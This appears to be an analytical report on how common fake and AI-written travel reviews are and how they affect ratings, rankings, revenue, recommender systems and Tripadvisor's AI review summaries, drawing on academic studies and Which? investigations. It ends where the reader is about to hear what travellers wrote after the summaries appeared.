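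The false-positive rate is also harder to estimate here. The flagged share rose from 0.9% to 10% in 2022, which Lambert connects to the release of tools such as ChatGPT, but ChatGPT was not released until the end of November that year. Some of the increase may reflect earlier writing tools, and some may be noise, because 3,947 reviews over about six years leaves only a few hundred per year. Again assuming 90% sensitivity, a flagged share of 20% in 2025 corrects to 21% if the true false-positive rate is 0.9%, and to 12.5% if it is 10%.

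The two surveys' figures for 2022 also differ, with 5.57% of reviews flagged in one and 10% in the other. People who write at length about expensive hotels may use more formal, regular prose, which a detector can misclassify as machine-written. A false-positive rate measured on one kind of review therefore can't safely be used to correct estimates for another.

Of the reviews flagged in the hotel survey, 56.7% gave five stars and 21% gave one. Lambert takes the first figure as a sign that AI reviews are mostly positive, but most reviews of luxury hotels are probably positive anyway. Without the same breakdown for unflagged reviews, these figures cannot show that hotels are using AI to praise themselves. The one-star reviews could equally come from angry guests who used a chatbot to draft their complaints.

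Originality.ai profits when people worry about synthetic text, and both articles invite readers to try its detector. The word "fake" in the Tripadvisor title adds to that worry by implying that every flagged review is dishonest, although the detector cannot tell whether the reviewer took the trip. However, the company did publish the 2019 figure that makes the correction possible.

Figures for single properties deserve even more suspicion. Tourism Update repeats a claim by the travel company Embark Beyond that, according to AI detection tools, bots or paid copywriters wrote over 40% of the Tripadvisor reviews of one luxury camp in Namibia. A tool that detects machine-written text cannot tell whether a human writer was paid. Someone looking for a shocking example can also test many camps and report only the worst result.

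### Four weeks without ChatGPT in Italy

In April 2023, Italians lost access to ChatGPT for about four weeks after the country's data-protection authority objected to how OpenAI handled personal data. Weilong Gu and Martin Spann of LMU Munich used the interruption to study how chatbots affect hotel reviews without having to identify which reviews were machine-written. The International Journal of Research in Marketing published their study in June 2026.

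*Hotel reviews changed when ChatGPT became available, study of Italian ban finds* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes a study that compared Tripadvisor reviews of 1,930 hotels in Italy with reviews of 2,979 hotels in Germany, France, Spain and Greece, where ChatGPT remained available. The study used difference-in-differences, and the effect of access to ChatGPT is the effect of the ban with the sign reversed. For example, if reviews of Italian hotels became five words shorter during the ban while those elsewhere became three words longer, the estimated effect of access would be to lengthen reviews by eight words.

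Science Says' *AI-written reviews are more extreme* (2026), which draws on 117,816 reviews, reports that hotels received 2% more reviews when ChatGPT was available, and that the reviews were 9% longer. The text was also more subjective, and one- and two-star reviews used harsher language. The increases in number and length were largest for reviews written on desktop devices. This is consistent with people pasting text from a chatbot in another tab, which was easier on a computer than on a phone.

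An earlier version of the work, *The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Consumer Reviews* (Gu and Spann, 2025), also found that ChatGPT increased the number of reviews written on desktop devices. It used only Germany and France for comparison. The later version added Spain and Greece, whose climate and beach tourism are closer to Italy's.

The estimates assume that, without the ban, reviews of Italian hotels would have changed in the same way as those elsewhere. This assumption is harder to defend in April, because Easter fell on 9 April in Italy and a week later in Greece, school holidays differ between countries, and Italy has a public holiday on 25 April. Any of these can change who travels and how much they write. A modest difference in travel could produce or hide an effect of 2%, but the 9% increase in length is harder to explain this way.

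The comparison groups reviews by where the hotel is, but the ban applied according to where the reviewer was. A German who stayed in Rome could use ChatGPT throughout the ban to write her review at home in Munich, while an Italian reviewing a hotel in Nice from his flat in Milan could not. Some Italians could also have used other writing tools or disguised their location. These gaps would make the measured effects smaller than the true ones. If only half of the people reviewing Italian hotels were cut off, the effect on them would be about twice the measured one.

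The study measures what happened when ChatGPT became available, and fraud is only one possible use of it. The ban affected both honest guests who needed help with their English and brokers who wrote fake reviews of hotels they had never seen, so the extra 2% could include reviews from both groups. The harsher one- and two-star reviews are some evidence of use by guests, because most fakes that Tripadvisor detects come from people praising their own business, who have no reason to make a complaint angrier. Science Says describes the findings as what people who use AI do, which the study cannot show because its data do not identify those people.

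Gu and Spann's results allow a rough estimate of how many reviews involved ChatGPT. If access to ChatGPT increased the number of reviews by 2%, then probably at least about 2% of reviews were written with its help. The 9% increase in average length suggests a larger share. If a share *a* of reviews used ChatGPT and each became *k* times as long, average length would rise by *a*(*k* − 1). A 9% rise therefore implies that *a* is 4.5% if ChatGPT tripled the length of those reviews, 9% if it doubled it, and 18% if it made them 50% longer.

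These figures are well above the 0.2% that the corrected Tripadvisor survey gives for 2023. The survey's margin of error would allow a true share of nearly 2%, so chance could explain much of the gap with the 2% estimate. Differences between the samples may explain the rest. Hotel guests in Europe often write in a second language, which gives them more reason to use a chatbot than someone reviewing a restaurant in Chicago. The detector may also have missed most of the reviews that ChatGPT had only lengthened, or the 9% may partly reflect something other than ChatGPT.

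### The range that the evidence allows

The table puts the estimates side by side. All of them depend on the assumptions already given.

| What the estimate covers | Estimated share |
|---|---|
| Fakes among reviews submitted to Tripadvisor, 2024 | 10–17% |
| Fakes among the reviews that remained there | 1–10% |
| Synthetic reviews of hotels on Tripadvisor in Europe, 2023 | 2–18% |
| Synthetic reviews on Tripadvisor in 20 North American cities, 2024 | 6–14% |
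| Synthetic reviews among long reviews of US luxury hotels on Google Maps, 2025 | 12–21% |

Tripadvisor's figure of 0.7% for synthetic reviews is best treated as a minimum for 2024. A share between 5% and 15% of reviews published that year would fit both the Italian study and the corrected survey, with a higher share among long reviews than short ones. The share has probably grown since then because chatbots have become better and more familiar, but none of the data come from 2026, and the available evidence isn't enough to estimate the increase.

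The evidence on fake reviews is thinner, because it comes almost entirely from the platforms' own decisions about which reviews are fake. A reasonable estimate is that roughly one in ten reviews submitted to Tripadvisor is fake, and a reasonable guess is that a few percent of the reviews travellers read there are. Platforms that verify bookings may have fewer fake reviews, at least of the kinds that don't require a stay.

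Adding the fake and synthetic shares would count some reviews twice. If 7% of reviews are synthetic and Foley is right that most of those are honest, fewer than 3.5% of all reviews are both synthetic and fake. If 3% of published reviews are fake, the overlap can't exceed 3%, and it could be close to zero if people still write most fakes themselves.

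## How fake reviews change ratings, rankings and revenue

The number of fake reviews needed to change a hotel's score depends mainly on how many reviews the hotel already has. A guesthouse with 20 reviews needs eight five-star fakes to go from 3.9 stars to 4.2, while a hotel with 5,000 reviews needs almost 1,900.

### The arithmetic of an average

Suppose a hotel has *n* reviews with a simple average of *m*, and someone adds *k* fakes of *s* stars each. The new average is (*nm* + *ks*) / (*n* + *k*). Setting this equal to a target *T* and solving for *k* gives

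*k* = *n*(*T* − *m*) / (*s* − *T*)

A hotel with 100 reviews needs 38 five-star fakes to raise its average rating from 3.9 to 4.2 (100 × 0.3 / 0.8 = 37.5). A rival needs only 10 one-star fakes to lower the average of a hotel with 100 reviews from 4.5 to 4.2 (100 × 0.3 / 3.2 = 9.4). Lowering the average takes fewer fakes because one star is further from 4.2 than five stars is.

| Existing reviews | Five-star fakes to lift 3.9 to 4.2 | One-star fakes to lower 4.5 to 4.2 |
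|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8 | 2 |
| 100 | 38 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 375 | 94 |
| 5,000 | 1,875 | 469 |

Fake five-star reviews raise an average less when it is already high. A hotel with 100 reviews needs 150 of them to go from 4.5 to 4.8. Removing bad reviews is much more efficient, if a hotel can find a way to do it. If 100 reviews average 3.9, removing ten one-star reviews lifts the average to just over 4.2, about the same gain as adding 38 five-star fakes.

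### Rounding, recency and small samples

Some sites round the score they show, so fake reviews change it only when they move the average past a rounding threshold. If a site rounds to the nearest half star, a hotel with 100 reviews averaging 3.9 has a displayed score of 4. Adding 38 five-star fakes raises the average to 4.2, which still appears as 4. Nine more raise it to 4.25, which appears as 4.5. A hotel with 100 reviews averaging 4.2 needs only seven five-star fakes to reach a displayed 4.5, and eight one-star fakes lower the displayed score of a hotel with 100 reviews averaging 4.5 by half a star.

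Giving recent reviews more weight makes the score easier to manipulate. *The Impact of Fake Reviews on Online Visibility* (Lappas, Sabnis and Valkanas, 2016) gives the example of a hotel with 1,000 reviews and an average of four stars. An attacker needs 500 one-star fakes to lower that average to three. If the site counts only the latest 100 reviews, 50 are enough.

With gradual weighting, the formula still works if *n* is the total weight of the existing reviews, counting a new review as 1. Suppose a hotel has 20 recent reviews at full weight and 80 older ones at a quarter weight. The total weight is 40, so if the weighted average is 3.9, the hotel needs 15 fakes to reach 4.2 instead of 38. The fakes also lose weight as they age, so the hotel has to keep buying them.

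A site can protect small samples by mixing in its overall average, μ, as though every hotel started with *c* extra reviews at that score. The formula becomes

*k* = [*n*(*T* − *m*) + *c*(*T* − μ)] / (*s* − *T*)

With *c* = 50 and μ = 4.0, a guesthouse with five reviews averaging 3.9 needs 15 five-star fakes to show 4.2, compared with two under a simple average. A hotel with 1,000 reviews and the same 3.9 average needs 388, only slightly more than the 375 it would need under a simple average. The protection also depends on the site's average rating. Ratings submitted to Tripadvisor in 2024 averaged 4.42, and using that figure for μ would lift the guesthouse above 4.2 without any fakes.

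### How far scores rise in practice

Watson, Matherly and Kirmani (2026), in *How Fake Review Alerts Help the Platform*, compared the quarterly ratings of 4,963 businesses where Yelp had detected review manipulation with those of about 150,000 others. When Yelp detects manipulation, it can put a public alert on the business's page for 90 days, and it excludes the offending reviews from the average rating.

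New ratings at the alerted businesses first rose significantly above the baseline almost four years before the alert. They peaked at 0.317 stars above the baseline two quarters before the alert. They fell once it appeared, and Watson and colleagues found no significant difference from the baseline in the three years that followed. The peak was higher for businesses caught offering payment or other incentives (0.385 stars) than for those with other suspicious activity (0.286 stars).

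The sample covers all trades, most commonly car dealers, movers and burger restaurants. The 0.317 rise is in the ratings submitted in one quarter, so the overall score of a business with many older reviews would have risen less. Yelp may have issued alerts partly because ratings had just jumped, which would exaggerate the peak. The later fall could have several causes, including businesses no longer buying reviews and harsher ratings from customers who saw the alert.

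In the years before their alerts, these businesses received 336,084 reviews, to which other users gave 510,691 "useful" votes. Watson and colleagues conclude that at least half a million people engaged with reviews of businesses that were manipulating the platform, but one person can cast many votes. An unknown share of the votes also went to honest reviews.

The estimates by Mayzlin and colleagues suggest smaller effects for hotels. At the average hotel in their sample, seven fake five-star reviews would raise the Tripadvisor score by 0.08, and six fake one-star reviews would lower it by 0.12.

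### How Lappas and colleagues modelled visibility

An increase of 0.1 stars is hard to notice on a hotel's page, but it can move the hotel above several others with similar scores. To study this, Lappas and colleagues collected more than 2.3 million Tripadvisor reviews of 4,709 hotels in 17 cities in January 2015. They then built a model of the site and simulated attacks on it, without posting any fake reviews.

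They define a hotel's visibility as the chance that a random traveller considers it, meaning that she clicks on it to learn more. In the model, a search has three steps:

1. The traveller chooses the features she needs from a list of 18, such as breakfast, parking or a pool.
2. The site removes the hotels that lack any of them and lists the rest in order of their reviews.
3. The traveller considers some of the listed hotels, with a probability that falls with their position.

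In symbols, with *q* for a combination of features and *p*(*q*) for the share of travellers who want it, the visibility of hotel *h* is

*v*(*h*) = Σ *p*(*q*) × Pr(*h* | *q*)

where the sum runs over all combinations. Suppose 60% of travellers want wifi and breakfast, and the other 40% want a pool. A hotel without a pool is invisible to the second group. If it's third on the first group's list, and 5% of them consider the hotel in that position, its visibility is 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.03. Fake reviews can't add a pool, but they can improve the hotel's position on the list.

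The researchers had no search logs, so they treated the features mentioned together in a review as one traveller's requirements. Of the 262,144 possible combinations, about 500 accounted for roughly 90% of the reviews in each city. This is a reasonable substitute for search data, although guests may write about whatever went wrong, such as broken air conditioning, even if few people search for hotels by that feature.

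One study ranked hotels in two ways, by simple average rating and by an imitation of Tripadvisor's popularity index. The imitation divides a hotel's reviews into half-year periods and gives each period one weight for its average rating and another for its number of reviews. A program searched for the weights that best reproduced Tripadvisor's real rankings, and the resulting index put 91% of hotel pairs in the same order as Tripadvisor.

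In the fitted formula, a hotel's average rating from the latest half-year counts five times as much as its average from the previous half-year, and about 60 times as much as its average from the half-year before that. The number of reviews counts for very little, since raising the latest average by 0.1 stars has about the same effect as 900 additional reviews. So at least in 2015, fake reviews would have helped a hotel's ranking mainly by raising its recent average.

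The third step needs an assumption about how far down the list travellers look. The two main versions are a steep curve, e^(−*x*) for position *x*, and a gentle curve, e^(−(2(*x* − 1)/*N*)²) for a list of *N* hotels. The table shows the chance that a traveller considers a hotel on a list of 50.

| Position | Steep version | Gentle version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 100% |
| 2 | 14% | Almost 100% |
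| 5 | 0.7% | 97% |
| 10 | 0.005% | 88% |
| 25 | Almost 0% | 40% |

Real behaviour probably lies between the steep and gentle versions. Lappas and colleagues cite research by Ghose and colleagues on hotel searches, in which moving up one place increased clicks by about 10% on average. At that rate, the tenth hotel would get about 42% as many clicks as the first, compared with almost none in the steep version and nearly as many as the first in the gentle one.

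### How few fakes were enough

In each simulated attack, one hotel tried to overtake a rival that was at least as visible. It could post five-star reviews of itself, one-star reviews of the rival, or both. For every pair of hotels in a city, the program calculated the fewest fake reviews needed.

The mixture always needed the fewest. Which of the two pure strategies did better depended on how people read the list:

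| Strategy, with up to 1,000 fakes | Attacks that succeed, steep version | Attacks that succeed, gentle version |
|---|---|---|
| Praise itself | About 70% | About 60% |
| Attack the rival | At most 40% | Up to 90% |

If travellers look only at the first few hotels, a hotel in 30th place gains almost nothing by pushing a rival from 20th to 31st, but enough fake positive reviews of its own can move it into the top few. If travellers look further down the list, attacking the rival becomes more useful, because the rival has more visibility to lose and a one-star review lowers an average more than a five-star review raises it.

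The best-known result is that 50 fake reviews can be enough to overtake any competitor in some markets. In Los Angeles, under the steep version, 80% of all possible attacks on the imitation popularity index succeeded with a mixture of 50 fakes. Attacks on the simple average needed about 200 to reach the same success rate. In New York, with 200 fakes, 80% of attacks on the index and 60% of attacks on the average succeeded. Under the gentle version, nearly all attacks on the index succeeded with fewer than 50.

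"Any competitor" here means any one competitor. A hotel in 40th place could not necessarily reach first place with 50 fake reviews, because some of them may be one-star reviews of a single competitor, which don't help the hotel pass the others.

The index's emphasis on recent reviews made it easier to manipulate. All new fakes fall into the latest half-year, where reviews count most and honest ones are fewest. Lappas and colleagues propose swapping the weights of the latest half-year and the one before it. With this change, even 1,000 fakes were enough to complete only 50% of attacks under the steep version and 70% under the gentle one.

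The swap gives a platform up to six months to find fake reviews before they count fully. But it doesn't stop a patient attacker whose fakes go undetected that long, and a hotel that replaces its bad mattresses would have to wait for its ranking to reflect the improvement.

The figures so far assume that every fake gets through, but the researchers also simulated platforms that block some of them. When only a quarter got through, 50 attempted reviews were still enough to complete 40% of attacks on the index in Los Angeles, and 100 were enough for 60%. Tripadvisor's own figure for the share that got through in 2022 was similar, at 28%, though the true share was probably higher.

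Attackers can also post clumsy fake five-star reviews of a rival so that the platform blames the rival and lowers its ranking, a tactic the simulation did not include. Hotels that suffer ordinary one-star attacks seldom dispute them publicly. A complaint about small rooms, for example, is hard to disprove. About two-thirds of the negative reviews in the data had no reply, and only 5% of the replies disputed what the reviewer had written.

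The results show how sensitive a ranking formula can be to new reviews, but not how often hotels succeed with such attacks. Lappas and colleagues had no record of real attacks and no data on clicks. Tripadvisor has probably changed its index since 2015, and visitors now see the "Best Value" order by default.

### Two cases from Tripadvisor

In 2015, as Lappas and colleagues recount, the Italian magazine Italia a Tavola invented a restaurant, listed it on Tripadvisor and posted fake praise until the restaurant ranked first in its region. An invented restaurant's rating is the easiest to manipulate because there are no honest reviews to outweigh, and the fakes alone set the average.

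In 2019, Which? analysed almost 250,000 hotel reviews, focusing on hotels ranked in the top ten for popular destinations. As with the Travelodges, it looked for five-star reviewers with no other reviews. Two of the top ten hotels in Las Vegas had received 48% and 41% of their five-star reviews from such people. It found no such extremes in London, Paris, Cape Town or Barcelona.

Which? reported the 15 most suspicious hotels to Tripadvisor. The company confirmed that 14 of them had received suspicious reviews in the past year, and said that it had already penalised six and given two a red badge. None of the 14 displayed a warning when the investigators looked. Tripadvisor nevertheless rejected the investigators' method.

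The confirmation is strong evidence that the method could find manipulated hotels. It is little help in estimating how common such hotels are, because Which? reported only the 15 worst cases from a much larger group. It also doesn't prove that fake reviews put these hotels at the top of the rankings. The Jordanian hotel that lost 730 five-star reviews might have ranked first without them, and testing this would require comparing its rank before and after the removal.

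### What a higher rating is worth

Good restaurants tend to have both high ratings and many customers, so simply comparing revenue across ratings would mix the effect of the rating with that of the food. Michael Luca, an economist at Harvard Business School, separated the two with a regression discontinuity based on Yelp's rounding of average ratings to the nearest half star. A restaurant averaging 3.24 appeared with three stars and one averaging 3.26 with three and a half, although their food was probably about equally good. If the second earns more, the extra half star is the likely reason.

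Luca combined Yelp ratings of Seattle restaurants from 2003 to 2009 with revenue figures that, according to The Harvard Crimson (2011), came from the Washington State Department of Revenue. One more star increased revenue by 5% to 9%, according to Harvard Magazine's *HBS Study Finds Positive Yelp Reviews Boost Business* (2011). Ratings affected only independent restaurants, not chains, whose customers already know what to expect. In *Learning from the Crowd*, Anderson and Magruder (2012) applied the same method to reservations and found that an extra half star made restaurants sell out more often.

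Fake reviews could make this method unreliable. If owners just below a threshold buy enough fake reviews to cross it, more of the restaurants just above it will have cheated, and the two groups will no longer be alike.

Luca's estimate gives a rough idea of what fakes might earn. An independent restaurant with annual revenue of €500,000 and 100 reviews averaging 3.9 would need 47 fakes to move its displayed rating from 4 to 4.5 stars. At PromoSalento's bulk price of €8 each, they would cost €376. If half a star is worth half as much as a whole one, revenue would rise by 2.5% to 4.5%, or €12,500 to €22,500 over a year.

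That is a best case for the cheat. The new average would be 4.252, and a single honest three-star review would return the displayed rating to 4. The calculation also assumes that nobody notices the fakes and that disappointed diners don't retaliate with bad reviews. Luca measured the value of ratings without separating fake reviews from honest ones, so any revenue figure for fakes based on his work is an inference.

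### Tripadvisor and the restaurants of Rome

Ratings can affect revenue only if customers see them. In *The End of Tourist Traps*, Donati (2024) studied what happened after the European Union abolished roaming charges on 15 June 2017, which meant a visitor from Madrid could check Tripadvisor in Rome at no extra cost.

Donati matched Tripadvisor data on about 5,500 restaurants in the province of Rome with social-security records, which include revenue, wages and staff histories. He used difference-in-differences to compare restaurants that tourists were more and less likely to come across while walking away from an attraction. He did this separately for restaurants with low, medium and high ratings.

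After the change, annual revenue at high-rated restaurants rose by almost 7% compared with similarly rated restaurants less exposed to tourists. It rose by about 3% at mid-rated restaurants and not at all at low-rated ones. Low-rated restaurants became twice as likely to close. Those that survived hired more experienced staff, and their recent ratings improved by 0.09 stars.

Free data also gave tourists maps and search engines, so reviews may not explain all of the gains. But restaurants with higher Tripadvisor ratings gained more, which suggests that ratings, or the quality they reflect, influenced people's choices. Donati did not separate honest ratings from fake ones. His results imply that low ratings became more harmful to restaurants, and an owner could respond by hiring a better cook or by buying fake reviews. Buying reviews is cheaper, and if it works, it weakens the pressure that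 made Rome's restaurants improve.

### Reviews that affect the hotel next door

In *Spillover Effects of Online Reviews*, Karaman, Song and colleagues found that a hotel can suffer when a nearby rival gets bad reviews, although both the visibility model and common sense suggest it would benefit. In 2012 a large hotel group began publishing guest reviews on its own website, and no hotel in the group could opt out. The researchers estimated what each hotel's occupancy would have been without the reviews, using a combination of hotels in the same state but more than 15 km away. They did the same for competitors within 15 km.

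The average effect on the reviewed hotels was close to zero (−0.15%), but the standard deviation was 7.8%, so some had large gains or losses. Their competitors' occupancy tended to move in the same direction as theirs, rising by 0.39% on average when a reviewed hotel's occupancy rose by 1%.

Karaman and colleagues attribute this to what the hotels have in common. A review that praises a quiet street near the station also reflects well on the hotel across the road. In their numerical example, three hotels each start with a third of the market, and one receives good reviews. Its neighbour's share rises to 35% if guests think the information largely applies to the neighbour too, but falls to 25% if they think little of it does.

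A local event could also produce this pattern, since a big conference fills neighbouring hotels but not those 15 km away. But the link was stronger when the reviews contained more information about location, which a conference alone would not explain.

The study did not examine fake reviews, but its results suggest that a hotel that falsely accuses a neighbour of having bedbugs would probably gain some of its guests, while a false complaint about drug dealers on the corner may drive guests away from both hotels.

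### Studies that come closer to measuring fakes

Chen, Tang and colleagues (2021), in *Does interest alignment between hotels and online travel agencies intensify review manipulations?*, come closest to measuring how manipulation affects hotel revenue. They studied Ctrip, China's largest online travel agency and a booking-verified platform. Ctrip's partner hotels pay it a commission of 15% to 25%, while other hotels pay 8% to 10%. They suspected that the higher commission gives both the partner hotels and Ctrip a reason to inflate the partners' ratings, or at least gives Ctrip a reason to be lenient.

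They matched 2,838 partner hotels with others of the same city, star class and approximate price. To allow for real differences in quality, they subtracted the corresponding gap on Qunar, a travel search engine that earns its money mainly from advertising:

inflation = (partner − others on Ctrip) − (partner − others on Qunar)

The average was 0.175 points on a five-point scale. Ratings of partner hotels also varied less than those of other hotels, which Chen and colleagues take as a sign that someone had deleted bad reviews. That would fit the arithmetic, since deleting bad reviews raises an average with by far the fewest changes.

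To measure sales, a program checked every hotel's page each minute for seven weeks in early 2019 and recorded a booking whenever Ctrip announced one. Hotels with more inflated ratings sold less the following week. An increase in inflation of one standard deviation, about 0.8 points, was associated with roughly 2% lower sales, after controlling for the previous week's sales, price, size and other characteristics. The relationship was stronger for large, expensive and high-class hotels. The researchers attribute the lower sales to some travellers distrusting the ratings and others arriving with expectations that the hotel can't meet.

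This evidence is weaker than it may seem, because Chen and colleagues inferred the manipulation from a gap between two sites and never identified a fake or deleted review. The gap might instead exist because partner hotels treat Ctrip's customers better. Its size also depends on the method. The sites' plain averages imply about 0.06 points, and repeating the comparison with Fliggy, another Chinese agency, gave 0.028. Struggling hotels may have more reason to inflate their ratings, so poor sales could be a cause of the manipulation as well as a possible result. The study also covered only seven weeks, an unusual period for hotels because it included Chinese New Year.

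A 2018 study by Zhuang and colleagues, summarised by Chen and colleagues, could reconcile this result with Luca's. Using data from Expedia and Tripadvisor and a proxy for sales, it found that manipulation increased sales at first but reduced them as it became more frequent and intense. A few fake reviews may therefore earn a hotel roughly as much as a genuine rise in its rating would, while a hotel that buys hundreds may lose guests who no longer believe its score.

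## How recommendation systems and AI summaries pass the distortion on

Few travellers read more than a handful of a hotel's reviews. Software processes the rest to choose which hotels to suggest or to write a summary for the top of the page. A fake review can therefore affect a booking even if the traveller never reads it.

### How a recommender uses review text

Tripadvisor's popularity index ranks hotels in the same order for everyone. A recommender instead predicts how much a particular traveller would like each hotel. The basic technique, collaborative filtering, needs only ratings. If Ana and Ben have given similar scores to the same ten hotels, a hotel that Ben loved is a good suggestion for Ana.

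Review text helps a recommender because a rating doesn't include a reason. Ana and Ben may both give a Lisbon hotel four stars, Ana because her room was quiet and Ben because the bar stayed open until three. The recommender can find this difference in their reviews and use it to predict that they will disagree about the next hotel.

Ziv, Unger and Geva (2026), in *The Impact of LLM-Generated Reviews on Recommender Systems*, extended a widely used design, neural collaborative filtering, to include text:

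1. The program gives every traveller and every hotel a list of numbers, which it adjusts during training to fit past ratings.
2. A language model turns the traveller's latest reviews, and the latest reviews of the hotel, into more numbers. Each review becomes 384 of them, and reviews with similar meanings get similar numbers.
3. A neural network combines all these numbers and predicts the rating, from 1 to 5, that this traveller would give this hotel.
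4. The program sorts the hotels by predicted rating.

Training searches for the settings that minimise the average squared error. With *r* for real ratings and *p* for predicted ones, this is

[(*r*₁ − *p*₁)² + … + (*r*ₙ − *p*ₙ)²] / *n*

Fake ratings distort the numbers in the first step, and fake text distorts the numbers in the second. Because the program uses only a hotel's latest reviews, a few new fakes could supply most of the text it uses. Fakes could also mislead some guests more than others. For example, if a fake review praises the quiet rooms of a hotel that is above a nightclub, the recommender may suggest that hotel to light sleepers like Ana.

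### What happened when AI text replaced human text

Ziv and colleagues started with 79,180 Tripadvisor hotel reviews from September 2002 to December 2012, long before ChatGPT. They kept only English reviews for which both the traveller and the hotel had at least five reviews. This left 56,593 reviews of 1,969 hotels by 6,920 travellers.

They then had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, produce two new versions of every review. For the "polished" version, they gave the model the guest's text and ratings and asked it to make the draft coherent and consistent with those ratings. For the "generated" version, they gave it only the ratings, the dates and facts about the hotel such as its name, location and class. A platform might generate such text to fill gaps in its data, or offer it as a draft to guests who don't feel like writing.

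Both versions are synthetic but not fake, because each follows the original guest's ratings. The experiment therefore tests the effect of changing the wording while the ratings stay the same.

| | Human | Polished | Generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in words | 188 | 265 | 201 |
| Different words in the whole collection | 193,493 | 103,269 | 18,299 |
| Average similarity of two reviews (1 = identical) | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
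| Main emotions found, out of 28 | 22 | 14 | 9 |

Some of the lost vocabulary was probably misspellings that the model corrected. But the AI versions were also more alike, and they were slightly more positive and less negative, so an unhappy guest's review became a little milder while its star rating stayed the same.

To test the recommender, the researchers held back each traveller's latest review and had the program predict its rating. In a second test, they mixed a hotel the traveller had rated five stars with 99 random hotels they had not reviewed, and had the program rank all 100. The program scored 1 if it put the right hotel first, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third and so on, and 0 if the hotel fell outside the top ten. A random order would score about 0.03 on average.

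| Text available to the recommender | Average error in stars | Ranking score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.888 | 0.061 |
| Human | 0.781 | 0.078 |
| Polished | 0.798 | 0.067 |
| Generated | 0.821 | 0.063 |

Human reviews improved both rating predictions and rankings the most. Polished reviews gave about 84% of the improvement in predicted ratings that human reviews did, but only about 35% of the improvement in ranking. The ranking gains from both kinds of AI text were too small to distinguish from chance. A plausible reason is that polished text still shows whether a guest was happy, which is enough to predict a rating, but loses some detail about what that guest cares about.

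The gain from generated text may come mostly from the extra data used to write it. GPT-4o-mini was given the hotel's class, its location and the guest's separate scores for things like cleanliness, none of which the text-free recommender had. A recommender that used those facts directly might have done as well.

The researchers also trained the recommender on one version of the reviews, human or generated, and tested it on the other. When they trained it on human reviews and tested it on generated ones, it did about as well as before, with an average error of 0.781 and a ranking score of 0.077. When they trained it on generated reviews and tested it on human ones, it did worse (0.810 and 0.062). Most of the harm therefore came from the training data. A platform with a large archive from before 2022 could avoid much of this harm by training on those older reviews, although they will become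 less useful as hotels open and change.

Ziv and colleagues used training sets in which the text was either all human or all AI, but a more realistic synthetic share for 2024 is 5% to 15%. If the harm grows in proportion to that share, polishing one review in ten would add only about 0.002 stars to the average error. The experiment also used just one kind of recommender and a model that is weak by late-2026 standards. The results give little reason to worry about honest guests who polish their reviews, but they do not show how much damage false ratings would do.

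### How an AI summary is built

An AI summary gives every reader the same few sentences. According to Which? travel writer Pasola (2026), Tripadvisor says its software finds the most common themes in the past 12 months of reviews and turns them into a short overview, which it updates every month. The company says the software treats all reviews equally, whatever their rating.

A theme can be common in a hotel's reviews because many guests noticed the same thing or because someone bought reviews that mention it. Cheng, Gao and colleagues, in *The Effect of Review Summary*, examined the AI summaries of 619 American hotels soon after Tripadvisor introduced them in November 2023. Each summary drew on 65 reviews on average, and some drew on only 20. If a hotel with 20 honest reviews adds ten fakes that praise its breakfast, at least a third of its reviews will praise the breakfast.

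The model that writes the summary is unlikely to detect fake reviews. The general chatbots that Meng and colleagues tested detected only 9% of AI-written fakes from the text alone. A platform's account and device checks offer better protection, but they have to catch a fake review before it is summarized.

Honest reviews can also skew a summary. If only delighted guests write reviews, the summary will be overly positive. The summaries in Cheng and colleagues' sample had an average sentiment of 0.87 on a scale from −1 to 1, but hotel reviews are mostly positive anyway, so this doesn't prove that the software added bias.

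The software can also make mistakes with good input. Tripadvisor has acknowledged that it is looking into cases where its travel-planning chatbot, Ollie, used reviews for the wrong property.

### What Which? found missing

In July 2026, Which? (2026) published a comparison of several Tripadvisor summaries with the guest reviews below them. The summary for the Riu Palace Santa Maria, an all-inclusive resort in Cape Verde, described its cleanliness as "spotless" and mentioned "rave reviews" for its restaurants. In March, Which? had counted 102 mentions of food poisoning in the resort's reviews, though several mentions could concern the same guest. Of the 32 one- and two-star reviews the resort received between December 2025 and April 2026, 14 reported that someone in the party had fallen seriously ill.

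At least 412 people who say they became ill after staying there have joined a group legal action. RIU told Which? that its Cape Verde hotels follow the strictest international hygiene standards and have certification from outside firms. When Which? asked the chatbot Ollie about the risk of food poisoning at the resort, it answered that this was "quite unlikely".

At the Kaia Coracesium in Turkey, several guests described repeated sexual harassment by male staff. Two reported that an employee had followed their daughters to ask for their social media details. In the AI summary of the hotel's reviews, the service was "friendly", and the nearest thing to a warning was a mention of "lapses" that a few guests had noted.

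Google's summary for the Riu Palace did mention outbreaks of illness and birds in the buffet area, so automated summaries can include such warnings. Google may also draw on sources other than guest reviews. Its overview of the Britannia International hotel in London described Britannia as one of the UK's worst-rated hotel chains, which sounds more like press coverage than a guest's comment.

Tripadvisor told Which? that it fundamentally disagreed with the premise of the investigation. It said summaries are snapshots, readers can click through to the quotes behind them, and the feature has not hidden any reviews. It also said it automatically removes summaries from listings where travellers warn of serious incidents "such as death, drugging or sexual assault". Those examples do not include food poisoning or harassment short of assault, which may be why the two summaries stayed up.

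The company told Pasola that its software looks for common themes, so problems that are "serious but relatively rare" may not qualify, while a great location or a busy pool usually will.

Which? found that the summaries had left out complaints that appear to be real, though it was not looking for fake reviews. It reported only a handful of hotels with alarming reviews, so its findings can't show how often summaries omit such complaints.

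However, the same weakness would make fake praise more effective. Suppose a theme has to appear in 10% of reviews to enter the summary (an invented threshold). Ten complaints of illness among 100 reviews would qualify. If the hotel then adds ten fake reviews praising its pool, the complaints fall to 9.1% of reviews and disappear from the summary, although they all remain on the site.

### What travellers do with summaries

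An omission matters more if people stop reading the reviews. If 5% of a hotel's reviews mention illness, a traveller who reads ten at random has a 40% chance of seeing at least one that does, but a summary of common themes may not mention illness.

*When Generative Artificial Intelligence Meets Human Reviews* (Wang, Tong and Dong, 2025) reports a field experiment on the booking site Trip.com in which AI summaries led users to read fewer detailed reviews and look at more hotels. The summaries also increased purchase rates, especially when they offered information that was not obvious from the reviews. This increase suggests that the summaries helped people decide, but it doesn't show that they chose better hotels.

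Across three experiments with 764 participants, Jia, Chi and Chi (2024) found that people trusted summaries of hotel reviews more when a person had written them than when an AI had. When the reviews were negative, however, the source made no significant difference to participants' intention to book.

Cheng and colleagues studied what travellers wrote after the summaries appeared. They compared the same 619 hotels, in Texas, California and New York, on Tripadvisor and on Expedia, which had no such summaries. Their difference-in-differences covers the three months before and after the launch:

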